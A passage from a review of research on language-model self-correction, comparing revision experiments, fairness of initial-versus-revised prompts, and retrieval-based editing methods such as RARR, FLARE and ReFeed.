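| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| repaired / broken | 9.0 / 6.0 | 11.0 / 8.5 | 15.0 / 8.5 | 15.5 / 8.5 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

(The Gemini Pro column mixes two versions: Gemini 3 Pro for satisfiability and BBEH, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for Humanity's Last Exam.)

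On satisfiability, the models corrected themselves well. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed nearly three quarters of its wrong answers and kept all its right ones. Accuracy gains on Humanity's Last Exam were similar, but several models lost most of their right answers. Claude Haiku lost 8.5 of its 11 points of right answers, a retention rate of 23%, and its score rose only because it had so few to lose. Mistral Large, DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite also lost more than half of theirs. Revising this way is close to answering the question afresh, and a model with a higher starting score would have lost many more points.

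The satisfiability comparison is also flawed, because the revision prompt tells the model to check the clauses one by one, whereas the initial prompt asks only for an assignment that satisfies them all. A model given the checking instruction at the start might have done much better on its first attempt. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare revision with sampling several answers. The experiment therefore shows that checking helps, but not that it has to happen in a separate revision step.

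To see whether ease of checking explains the pattern more generally, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy each BBEH task's answers are to verify. These ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (rank correlation 0.65), as did ratings of how much reasoning each task needs (0.54). Movie recommendation scored very low on both and lost 4.3 points after revision.

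Gains were only loosely related to verifiability, though. The most verifiable task, finding the first mistake in a chain of reasoning about closing brackets, gained only 3.1 points, while logic-grid puzzles, which were rated below average for verifiability, gained the most, 16.2 points. For individual models, the correlation with verifiability ranged from 0.68 for Claude Haiku to 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, where it was not statistically significant. With only 23 tasks and model-generated ratings, the evidence is suggestive at best.

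### Revising compared with answering again

An answer can change between two calls even if the model doesn't see its earlier answer. To separate this effect from revision, Tao and colleagues compared a model revising its own answer with the same model answering the question again without seeing its first attempt. They ran each condition ten times on three tasks: MalAlgoQA, a multiple-choice task; TISER, a set of questions about the order of events; and film reviews, for which the model had to estimate the reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. For the ratings, the table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

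| Model | MalAlgoQA: again | MalAlgoQA: revised | TISER: again | TISER: revised | Ratings: again | Ratings: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 73.8% | 74.2% | 47.1% | 47.5% | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.7% | 76.2% | 49.4% | 49.0% | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 80.9% | 53.0% | 54.8% | 1.59 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4o | 79.4% | 79.2% | 52.6% | 52.8% | 1.74 | 2.01 |
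| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7% | 95.4% | 54.0% | 53.6% | 1.81 | 1.96 |

On the two tasks with objective answers, seeing the earlier attempt made almost no difference except for Claude, which did significantly worse on MalAlgoQA and significantly better on TISER. The paper's text states that revision never produced a significant gain, but its own table contradicts this. On the film ratings, revision made all five models worse.

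Part of that last result comes from the prompt, which presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues instead told models to revise a rating only if they could identify a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and the harm shrank but did not disappear. Because the earlier answer was attributed to another annotator, the models were also not knowingly judging their own work, even if the information they saw was the same.

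People did better under the same instructions. Four or five non-expert crowdworkers answered each question. On average, they improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on MalAlgoQA and from 38.2% to 40.0% on TISER, and their error on the ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00. They revised less often than the models, and more of their changes were improvements. However, no group answered again without seeing the first attempt, which would have been the most useful control. Some of the five-point gain on MalAlgoQA may therefore come from practice or from a second look at the question.

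### Does revision need new information?

Tao and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a model revising its own answer gets no new information. They conclude that revision without external information cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer, and that apparent reflection is only another sample from the same model.

Stated formally, the premise is correct. Let X be the question, Y the right answer, A₁ the initial answer and A₂ the revision. The model produces A₂ from X, A₁, its fixed weights and some random sampling. With the weights taken as given, A₂ therefore carries no further information about Y:

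I(Y; A₂ | X, A₁) = 0

However, the same reasoning applies to the initial answer. The model produces A₁ from X alone, so I(Y; A₁ | X) is also zero. If zero conditional information meant that revision could not help, it would also mean that working through a problem step by step could not help, which is plainly false.

The formula describes an ideal reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from the question. Such a reasoner has no uncertainty about the answer to a mathematics problem, because the question determines it. A language model has done only limited computation, so more computation can reveal conclusions that were implicit in the question.

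A small formula shows the difference. Suppose that all three of these clauses must hold:

- a is true or b is true
- a is false or c is true
- b is false or c is false

A model's proposed assignment makes a true and b and c false. The first and third clauses hold, but the second fails because a is true and c is false. Changing c to true fixes the second clause without breaking the others. The check uses only information in the question, but it still reveals an error the model had not worked out. With 20 variables, there are over a million assignments, but testing any one takes a single pass through the clauses.

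For the same reason, the flaw in Stav and colleagues' prompts does not save the argument. The instruction to check each clause may have belonged in the first prompt, but additional computation on the same formula still repaired a third of Mistral Large's answers. The crowdworkers' improvement is also hard to reconcile with the theory, since they had no outside information either. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their empirical measure of information gain restates the change in accuracy or error, so it can show that revision failed in their experiments but gives no independent reason why it had to fail.

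The argument does hold when the answer depends on information that is in neither the question nor the model's weights. Reflection will not reveal the birthplace of a politician who never appeared in the training data. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' tests, CoVe did better than the search-based system PerplexityAI on more common facts but worse on very rare ones. The film ratings are a similar case, because a review does not fully determine the rating its writer chose.

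Even where extra computation could help, checking is not always easier than answering. It tends to be easier when the answer can be tested directly, such as an assignment of values or a number that can be substituted back into an equation. Many answers can't be tested this way. To check an answer of C on a multiple-choice question, a model generally has to solve the question again, and whatever misled it before can mislead it again. In satisfiability problems, a proposed assignment is easy to check, but no known quick test always confirms that no assignment works. Stav and colleagues used only formulas that had a solution.

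The check also must not fail on the same questions as the answer. Recalculating the yogurt bill by the same method would probably repeat any misunderstanding in the original. Hiding the draft, as CoVe does, removes one way for an error to spread from the answer to the check. The model also has to carry out the check accurately, which is less likely for a formula with hundreds of clauses than for one with three.

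### Errors in the model's own words

A model may be able to recognise an error and still not react to it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, a paper since revised, tested this by planting the same mistake in two places. In one condition, the user states that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the statement stands in the model's own unfinished response, and the model continues from there. The errors in the full benchmark range from slips like this one to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which accuracy drops when the error appears as the model's own:

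blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 open-weight models without reasoning training. These models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors, because they did so when a user made them. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. For Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode switched off, average accuracy rose from 11.7% to 86.8%. Models with reasoning training had little or no blind spot even without the added word, which Tsui attributes to training examples that contain mistakes followed by corrections.

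The benchmark measures whether a model corrects itself unprompted in the middle of a response, whereas most self-correction methods explicitly ask for a review. Every item also contains an error, so it is always appropriate to prompt the model with "Wait". The score shows how often the model fixes errors but not how often it keeps right answers, which "Wait" might also lead it to abandon.

Planted errors are also easier to recognise than natural ones. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and presented them as a user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share of errors that models know enough to correct, so the true share could be higher.

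Small models have trouble diagnosing their errors even with a lot of help. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, and asked them to write a hint that did not give the answer away. The models then tried the question again with that hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points, and some of that gain could be luck, since the procedure used the answer key and retried only wrong answers. Longer hints tended to do worse, often because the models had begun to repeat themselves or invent a continuation of the problem.

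### Recent reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer and often reconsider along the way, so a separate revision round has less to correct. Stav and colleagues found that revision raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the open-answer BBEH questions by 1.4 points, correcting 1.8% of all answers and making 0.4% wrong. Tao and colleagues found small losses on MalAlgoQA, where GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

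The larger effects in Zhang's survey are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 11.2 points on Corr2Cause, but it is a small model, and short token limits affected at least some of the reasoning runs. On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers and replaced 31 correct answers with wrong ones. It had reached its limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens on about half of its initial attempts. In such cases, a second call may mainly give the model time to finish reasoning.

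Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, studied the revisions models make within their reasoning. They gave 11 models 400 rebus puzzles, which encode a word or phrase in the shape, position and sound of characters, and compared the first candidate answer in each visible reasoning trace with the final one. All 11 models were more accurate in their final answers than in their first candidates. Among the models whose first candidates were often right, Qwen 3.8 Max improved most, from 50.0% to 58.4%. It corrected 22.8% of its wrong first candidates and abandoned 5.9% of its right ones. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 55.3% for Kimi K3 and from 14.6% to 19.4% for Claude Opus 4.8.

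A first candidate answer in a reasoning trace is more tentative than a finished answer, so these gains are not directly comparable with those from a second round. The visible traces also range from about 100 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol to over 19,000 for Kimi K3, and for some models they probably show only a fragment of the reasoning.

Depending on the model, between 33% and 67% of the visible traces in which it explicitly detected a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. Models also found better interpretations and then dropped them. Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped 653 of the 1,084 it found. In a follow-up experiment, Guo and colleagues removed the earlier reasoning once a model had detected a conflict. The models then kept their wrong candidates less often, but they reached the right answer only slightly more often. When allowed to explore several branches, the models could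 generate the correct answer in one branch and still choose a different answer.

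## Fairness to the initial answer: instructions, information and training

The satisfiability gains that Stav and colleagues reported mix the effect of revising with the effect of a better instruction, because only the revision prompt told the models to check each clause. Many self-correction experiments have this problem. The revision step often has clearer instructions, extra documents or special training as well as a draft to work from, and a before-and-after comparison counts the effects of all these differences as correction.

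### Realistic and fair setups

Kamoi and colleagues address this in their second classification, which divides realistic setups, those someone could use in an actual application, into fair and unfair ones. In a fair setup, the model produces its initial answer "with best effort, using information that self-correction modules can access". This information includes tools and fine-tuning as well as text.

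| Setup | Resources for the two steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic (fair) | Both steps have the same model and the same information | CoVe, in which the model answers its own verification questions |
| Fair-asymmetric | The correction step has more, but the initial answer had as much as it could use | Reflexion's coding experiment, with feedback from an interpreter |
| Unfair-asymmetric | The correction step has something that could have improved the initial answer | RARR, which searches the web only after answering |
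| Unrealistic | The correction step has oracle information | RCI, with the answer key as its stopping rule |

Some papers use "fair" in another sense. *AMTFV* (2026), which proposes a tool-based way of checking mathematical answers, describes its design as having "within-model fairness" because all the revision methods it compares start from the same stored initial answer. One method therefore cannot beat another just because it started from a better answer. But if a weak prompt produced the shared answer, every method's gain will look too large.

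### Three research questions

Whether language models can correct their own mistakes is too vague a question to test, so Kamoi and colleagues replace it with three. They number them, but descriptive names are easier to follow:

- **Unaided:** can a model improve its best-possible initial answer using only its own abilities?
- **Assisted:** can it improve its best-possible initial answer with the help of external information?
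- **Comparison:** is the final output better than what other methods produce?

| Requirement | Unaided | Assisted | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic setup | yes | yes | yes |
| Same information for both steps | yes | no | no |
| Best-possible initial answer | yes | yes | no |
| Comparison with the initial answer | yes | yes | no |
| Comparison with strong baselines | no | no | yes |

An unfair setup can still show which of two systems performs better, because that comparison doesn't involve the initial answer. Suppose a system answers from memory with 40% accuracy, then searches the web, revises and reaches 70%. A rival that searches before answering gets 65%. The first system is the better one to use. But the experimenters cannot conclude that revision added 30 points, since the rival's score suggests that the documents alone account for most of the gain.

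A paper may address different questions in different experiments without making this explicit. On arithmetic, Kim, Baldi and McAleer compared RCI only with the model's own initial answers, which bears on the question of unaided self-correction, but on computer tasks they compared it with rival methods. Kamoi and colleagues think unrealistic setups cannot answer any of the three questions, although oracle runs can still give an upper bound.

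### Instructions: the Self-Refine case

Self-Refine is a 2023 method in which a model writes an answer, gives itself feedback and revises, with a separate prompt for each step and no additional training. One of its test tasks was constrained generation, in which the model must write coherent text that uses every word in a list of 20 to 30. The score is the share of the listed words that appear in the text.

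Huang and colleagues noticed that the prompt for the initial answer never clearly told the model to use all the listed words. It consisted of ten worked examples followed by the new list. Each example they print pairs five words with a single sentence. The feedback prompt asked which concepts were missing, so the model received the requirement only after writing its first answer.

They reran the experiment on GPT-3.5, first with the published prompts and then with a new initial prompt that asked for a paragraph including "\*ALL\*" of the concepts.

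| Experiment | Initial answer (1 call) | After correction (7 calls) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 44.0 | 67.0 | +23.0 |
| Rerun, published prompts | 53.0 | 61.1 | +8.1 |
| Rerun, new first prompt | 81.8 | 75.1 | −6.7 |

The printed sample outputs show how much the first prompt mattered. Given the same list of 30 words, the published prompt produced one sentence that uses 16 of them, while the new prompt produced a long paragraph that uses 29, all except "rest".

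A single call with a better prompt scored 14.8 points higher than Self-Refine's published corrected score, which took seven calls. This is strong evidence against choosing Self-Refine over a better initial prompt. The published 23-point gain is also not evidence that a model can correct its answers unaided, because the feedback prompt supplied part of the task description.

The drop from 81.8 to 75.1 is harder to interpret. The new prompt asked for all the words, asked for a paragraph instead of a sentence and, as printed, left out the ten examples. Self-Refine's developers could have made any of these changes, so the comparison of first prompts is still valid. But Huang and colleagues kept the old correction prompts, which may have worked badly on paragraphs, since the feedback prompt asks what is missing "from the sentence". Checking for missing words is very easy, and Kamoi and colleagues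 list constrained generation among the tasks where they expect self-correction to work well. A correction prompt written for paragraphs might therefore have raised the score above 81.8.

Kamoi and colleagues found worse mismatches in two other Self-Refine tasks. In the dialogue task, the prompt for the initial answer listed ten desired traits of a response, but it described "Interesting" as a response that "is not interesting" and "Engaging" as one that was not very engaging and did not encourage further conversation. The feedback prompt then marked responses down for being dull. In the sentiment task, the model had to turn a positive review into a negative one. Some examples for the initial answer showed milder changes, such as from very positive to positive or from positive to neutral. The examples for revision all went from positive to negative, and their feedback told the model to make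 the result "extremely vile and negative".

*Beyond Output Critique* (2026) still reprints Self-Refine's sentiment scores, including GPT-4's rise from 3.8 to 36.2, and describes the gains on sentiment and dialogue as substantial. In the same table, the gains on mathematics are at most 0.2 points.

Self-Refine also reveals a gap in the classification. Kamoi and colleagues define intrinsic setups as a kind of fair setup, but they list Self-Refine as intrinsic while noting that its initial prompts are weak. A task requirement is better treated as information. If the feedback prompt reveals a new requirement, the correction step has information that the initial answer lacked, so the setup is unfair-asymmetric even without an outside tool or document.

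### Revising for harmlessness

Initial prompts can also omit requirements that seem too obvious to state. In the revision step of Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model answers a request, criticises its answer for harmfulness and rewrites it. Kamoi and colleagues object that the initial prompt did not tell the model to avoid harmful content. The rewritten answer is less harmful, but adding that instruction to the initial prompt might have had the same effect.

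Huang and colleagues are more favourable to this use of self-correction. They accept that earlier work succeeded in changing the style or safety of responses, and suggest that models are better at judging whether a response is inappropriate than at finding errors in their own reasoning. The two positions are compatible, because a model may recognise harmful text well enough to correct it, but measuring what correction adds still requires a first prompt that asks for harmless answers.

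The objection also matters less for some purposes. Bai and colleagues used the revised answers as training data, for which only the quality of the final text matters. This is a form of the comparison question, and the natural baseline is a set of answers written under a harmlessness instruction from the start.

### Matching instructions in newer studies

Stav and colleagues knew of this criticism and report checking that their correction prompts added no new task information, hidden labels or constraints. The printed prompts meet that standard, but the first and revision prompts still differ in ways that could affect accuracy. On the BIG-Bench Extra Hard questions with open answers, the first prompt describes the model as a "precise short-answer engine" and requests the exact string or number. The revision prompt adds, "You may think step by step". This permission reveals nothing about the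 task, but it may account for some of the improvement on these questions, because working through a problem in writing can help a model solve it. It does not guarantee a gain, since the multiple-choice prompts differed in the same way and two of the five models scored slightly lower after revision.

For Humanity's Last Exam, the initial and revision prompts both called for step-by-step reasoning, and only the gains for DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were statistically significant. The prompts matched even more closely for Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word in six attempts. Both gave the same rules and strategy tips, and the revision prompt added only that another player had suggested a guess, which the model could accept or replace. On a scale where 1 means guessing the word first time and 0 means failing, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.307 to 0.365 and Gemini 3.1 Flash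 Lite from 0.088 to 0.275. The other three models showed no significant improvement. These gains are better evidence of unaided correction than the larger satisfiability gains.

Even a short cue can amount to a new instruction. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) tests whether models that draw careless causal conclusions in practical settings recover when asked to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships". The cue doesn't suggest a conclusion, but it tells the model which kind of mistake to look for. The recovery rate therefore shows that the model can reason more carefully when prompted. To show that a second attempt is needed, the experimenters would have to put the cue in the first prompt too.

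The other way to match the prompts is to remove the extra help from the correction step. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) runs Self-Refine with generic feedback prompts, on the grounds that task-specific ones "can artificially inflate performance". This makes the before-and-after comparison fairer, but it also weakens Self-Refine, which the paper uses as a baseline for a new method. Moving the task-specific advice into the first prompt would have kept the baseline strong.

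### Information

The same rule applies to information. For its initial answer, the model should have access to everything the correction step can consult that it could have used at that point. A web page about a politician's birthplace is available before the model answers, so keeping it for the correction step is unfair. Feedback from a code interpreter can be fair, because an error message doesn't exist until the model has written a program and the program has been run.

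A draft answer can suggest search terms that the question does not contain, and Kamoi and colleagues count this among the situations where correction can bring a real benefit. For a fair comparison, the model should search as well as it can from the question alone before it writes the draft. The gain from correction is then whatever improvement the draft-based search adds.

Grading criteria are also information, and giving them to a model can raise its score substantially. *RefineBench* (2025) scores answers against checklists. Llama-3.1-70B went from 4.7% to 4.6% over five rounds of refining its own answers without the checklist. With the complete checklist available during refinement, its fifth-round score was 43.6 points higher than without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 44.5 points higher. *RefineBench* takes this as a sign that models have some ability to refine their answers but struggle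 to identify what needs fixing.

That may be right, but it depends on how well the models would have done with the checklist in the first prompt. If they would have scored just as high, the result shows only that they can follow a list of requirements. In practice, a user who knows the criteria can state them at the start, so a fair test would include them in the first prompt. If only the benchmark's designers know the criteria, giving them to the model is close to oracle feedback.

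### Training

When researchers fine-tune only the corrector, some of its improvement over the initial answer may come from the extra training rather than from correcting, and better prompts cannot fix this. Suppose a model scores 50% on a set of mathematics problems, and a copy trained to turn wrong solutions into right ones raises the score to 65%. The copy has also learned mathematics from this training. If it would score 63% on the same problems without seeing any draft, at most two of the 15 percentage points gained come from correcting.

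Kamoi and colleagues make this criticism of work by Welleck and colleagues, who trained their correction models more heavily than the models that wrote the initial answers. The remedy is to train the answering step on the available data too. SelFee, for example, fine-tuned Llama models on ChatGPT's answers as well as on its feedback and revisions. An easy additional test would be to give the trained corrector the question with a blank or irrelevant draft. If accuracy hardly changes, the corrector makes little use of the draft and mostly solves the problem from scratch.

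Training both steps together reduces the imbalance but may not remove it. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) argues that training should raise accuracy on the first attempt as well as the second, since an ideal model would need little correction. It describes SCoRe, a two-stage reinforcement-learning method. The first stage rewards good second attempts while a penalty keeps first attempts close to what the model would have written before training. The second stage rewards both attempts. After the first stage alone, the gap between attempts would be misleading because the penalty holds back the first attempt. Even after the second stage, the strictest baseline would be a model trained to answer only once, using the same data and the same amount of computation.

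### Checklists for positive and negative results

Kamoi and colleagues turn these requirements into a checklist for studies that report successful correction.

| What the study should do | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State the research question and the type of setup | all three questions | required |
| Use no oracle information | all three | required |
| Report the annotations and computing cost behind any fine-tuning | all three | required |
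| Measure the quality of the feedback directly, for example by error-detection accuracy | all three | recommended |
| Use strong prompts for the initial answer | unaided, assisted | required |
| Use an intrinsic setup | unaided | required |
| Use any external tools or knowledge to improve the initial answer as much as possible | assisted | required |
| Fine-tune the model that writes the initial answer as much as possible, if the corrector is fine-tuned | assisted | required |
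| Find the smallest amount of training data that makes correction work | assisted | recommended |
| Test correction of a stronger model's mistakes | assisted | recommended |
| Compare with strong baselines at similar computing cost | comparison | required |

The recommendation to test a stronger model's mistakes fits poorly with the paper's own rule that correction by a different model cannot be used to answer the assisted question. It is probably best read as a suggestion for extra evidence. The list also omits retention and recovery rates, which would show whether a gain came from repairing more wrong answers or breaking fewer correct ones.

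Experimenters can also produce a failure by putting too little effort into the correction step, so studies that report negative results have a checklist of their own:

- State which research question the result refutes and which type of setup it used (required).
- Use strong prompts for correction, such as the best available methods for evaluating an answer without a reference solution (required).
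- If the experiment leaves out tools or knowledge that real applications would have, say explicitly that it tested correction under weak conditions (required).
- Test correction with those tools or that knowledge too (recommended).

By this standard, the drop from 81.8 to 75.1 on constrained generation is weak evidence against correction, because the correction prompts came from a different version of the task. Huang and colleagues' reasoning experiments are stronger evidence, since none of the three feedback prompts they tried on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 improved results. On BoolQ, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* found an average loss with each of its five revision instructions, and more forceful encouragement to switch added more broken answers than repaired ones. A loss across all five instructions is unlikely to come from one poor choice of wording, though a more elaborate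 critique might have helped.

Kamoi and colleagues suggest strengthening feedback by using written evaluation criteria or splitting the answer into parts. Anyone who follows that advice has to revisit the first prompt, because criteria that help a critic may also improve the original answer.

### How good is "best possible"?

No experiment can literally meet the "best possible" standard, because someone may always find a better prompt. But ordinary benchmark prompts can clearly be improved. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that more structured prompts raised scores over the standard ones in HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, and changed the ranking of models on five of seven benchmarks. Smaller open models gained more than o3 Mini, a reasoning model, so a weak first prompt may exaggerate correction gains most for small models. *Optimization before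 Evaluation* (2026) also found that automatic prompt optimisation changed which models performed best, and recommends optimising prompts before evaluating models to choose one for an application. It tried only two optimisation methods and did not repeat the runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

However, searching for better prompts can stop producing gains. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) applied several optimisers to eight models solving chess puzzles. None of the optimisers improved GPT-5.6's average score, and two validated no new prompts and returned the original. The 141 optimisation runs and 24 baseline evaluations on the puzzles cost around $800 in total, so most research groups can afford a serious search for a good first prompt.

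General advice such as "check your work" raises a deeper problem, because a first prompt could tell the model to draft an answer, look for mistakes and fix them before replying. If the best-possible initial answer includes all of that, it already contains intrinsic self-correction. The answer to whether a model can improve on that initial answer unaided would then be no, almost by definition.

Huang and colleagues propose a more practical standard, which is to put equal effort into designing the initial and correction prompts. Anything the correction prompts say about the task, its requirements or what makes a good answer should also appear in the initial prompt. The experimenters should develop both with the same budget, using questions that they keep out of the final test, and stop when changes no longer raise the score on those questions. The request to review an existing answer can stay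 in the correction step alone, because the experiment is meant to measure its effect. General checking advice should go into a separate control run, where the model receives it at the start and answers once. If that run scores as high as the full correction loop, the advice was useful but the second round was unnecessary.

A self-correction result applies only to the prompts used in the experiment. A better first prompt could erase a reported gain, as it did for constrained generation. Self-correction that failed could also succeed with a better correction prompt. Publishing both prompts in full lets other researchers test whether better ones change the result.

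## External knowledge: checking answers against retrieved text

A search can supply a fact that the model never learned. However, the model could often have used the same text for its first answer, so part of any gain may not come from correction. The text may also be out of date, misleading or about something else.

### RARR: research, then revise

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built a system that edits a finished passage to agree with web pages. It uses PaLM, a Google language model, with a few worked examples in each prompt. The process has five steps:

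1. A language model writes a passage from memory.
2. PaLM reads the passage and writes questions that cover its claims. The system samples three sets of questions and pools them.
3. Google Search returns five pages for each question. The system cuts them into four-sentence snippets and keeps the most relevant one.
4. PaLM works out which answer the passage implies and which answer the snippet implies, and decides whether they agree.
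5. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words at fault and rewrites the passage with as few changes as possible.

The last two steps repeat for every question, each time on the latest version of the passage. In one worked example, the passage includes the claim that a sleeper's nostrils alternate about every 45 minutes. A search finds a figure of about two hours, and the edit changes only the number. CoVe follows similar steps, except that the model answers its verification questions from memory.

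Gao and colleagues evaluated the edits in two ways. Attribution is the percentage of sentences that human annotators judged fully supported by the retrieved snippets. On its own, this would reward an editor that threw the passage away and pasted in a web page, so they also measured preservation. It is zero if annotators decided that the edit changed the passage's intent. Otherwise it is:

preservation = 1 − (number of character edits ÷ length of the original passage)

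with a minimum of zero. The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor that its developers had fine-tuned on Wikipedia passages. Both used the same retrieved evidence, on 150 passages of each kind.

| Passages | Editor | Attribution, before → after | Intent kept | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 |
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 |
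| Reasoning chains | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 92.6 | 84.6 |
| Reasoning chains | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Dialogue replies | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 |
| Dialogue replies | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 39.7 | 23.7 |

EFEC often reduced a whole passage to one sentence, which is easier to support. RARR kept most of the text, but more than half of the sentences still lacked full support after editing. Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the factual answers by hand and reached full attribution with 88% preservation, so the need to preserve the text does not explain RARR's low attribution.

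A passage can also be fully attributable to retrieved text and still be inaccurate. One passage claimed that California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence turned up an article supporting it, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" turned up a newer article in support of South Carolina. The passage could get a perfect attribution score with either state.

Gao and colleagues tested accuracy separately by having PaLM extract a short answer from each passage. RARR's edits raised accuracy by roughly 5% on the factual questions and lowered it slightly on yes-or-no reasoning questions. In one passage, Homer Simpson had five fingers on each hand and so needed only one hand to count to five. RARR correctly changed the number of fingers to four but did not change the conclusion.

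### FLARE and ReFeed: searching during or after the answer

RARR starts only after a passage is complete, when an early mistake may already have shaped everything after it. FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, searches while the model is still writing. It first searches on the user's question, and then the model drafts one sentence at a time. FLARE keeps a draft sentence if the model gives every word in it a high enough probability. Otherwise, FLARE searches again with the draft sentence as the query, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results.

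An error in the draft can make the search retrieve the wrong text. If the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, a search for that sentence may return pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore either deletes the low-probability words from the query or turns them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with text-davinci-003 on up to 500 questions per benchmark. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia articles, the model scored 28.2% from memory, 39.4% with a single search at the start and 51.0% with FLARE. A single search thus gave about half of FLARE's gain. The other half seems to depend on what the model searched for. When the system searched at every sentence, it scored 39.0% using the previous sentence as the query and 48.8% using a draft of the next sentence.

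ReFeed, by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Models via Plug-and-Play Retrieval Feedback*, searches only once the answer is complete. It combines the question and the answer into one query, retrieves ten Wikipedia passages and asks the model to refine its answer. Yu and colleagues compared it with the same model answering from memory and with a version that searched first. These are the exact-match scores for text-davinci-003 without worked examples:

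| Benchmark | From memory | Search first | ReFeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.9 | 31.7 | 39.6 |
| TriviaQA | 65.8 | 61.4 | 68.9 |
| HotpotQA | 26.0 | 35.2 | 41.5 |

ReFeed's lead over searching first may not come from correction, because the full system has two features that the search-first version lacks. It samples several first answers to widen the search, and it keeps whichever of the initial and revised answers the model assigns the higher probability. With Codex, another OpenAI model, ReFeed led by only 1.1 to 2.5 points, and removing each feature separately lowered its score by 0.5 to 1.4 points. If the two effects are additive, ReFeed without these features would score about the same as searching first. Yu and colleagues did not report a run with both removed.

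### Separating the value of search from the value of correction

Kamoi and colleagues class ReFeed, like RARR, as unfair-asymmetric because it searches only after answering. Starting from an answer written from memory is also unusual in practice. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of evidence-based text generation, 58% of the methods using external evidence retrieve it before writing and 18% afterwards.

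A fair experiment needs two independent choices: whether the model searches before its first answer, and whether it searches and revises afterwards. Together they give four cells. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about local history, with these invented results:

| | No correction | Search and revise afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer from memory** | 420 right | 660 right |
| **First answer after a search** | 640 right | 700 right |

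The bottom row is the fair measure of correction, because the initial answer there already draws on a search. Correction adds six percentage points in that row and 24 in the top row, but searching first adds 22 points without any correction. A study that ran only the top row would therefore exaggerate the contribution of correction fourfold.

A developer who can run only one search should instead compare the cells on the diagonal, where answering first is slightly better (660 against 640).

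Even the six points have several possible causes. To correct its answer, the model received more documents, read the question a second time and searched with queries based on its draft. Another control can isolate the effect of basing the queries on the draft. In this control, the second search returns the same number of documents, but the model writes its queries from the question alone. If that version got 685 questions right, the draft-based queries would account for 15 of the 60 extra right answers.

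*RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) reports all four cells for RARR. GPT-3.5 wrote biographies, and another OpenAI model checked the individual facts against Wikipedia.

| | No correction | RARR afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer from memory** | 78.9 | 79.6 |
| **First answer after a search** | 93.4 | 85.5 |

Searching before writing added 14.5 points. RARR added 0.7 points to the biographies written from memory but lowered the score of those written after a search by 7.9. CRITIC, another method that can search during correction, gained 6.3 points in the top row and lost 1.4 in the bottom one. Li and Flanigan ran both methods themselves to compare them with their own, so a better-tuned RARR might lower the score less. But while designing their method, they also found that correcting every statement introduced new errors when the first answer already used search results, so they added a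 step that leaves a statement alone unless the documents contradict it.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result for citations. It compared models that cite sources while writing with systems that add citations to a finished draft, and found that attribution quality depended mainly on retrieval in both.

### Can a draft improve the search?

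The best reply to the fairness objection is that a draft answer can lead to documents that a search on the question alone would miss. Yu and colleagues give the example of a question about when the film *Deadpool 2* was released. A search on the question found an article with the planned date, June 1, 2018, which was also the model's wrong answer. Adding that answer to the query helped the search find a passage that mentioned the same date and explained that the film had come out on May 18, having been "previously scheduled for release on June 1".

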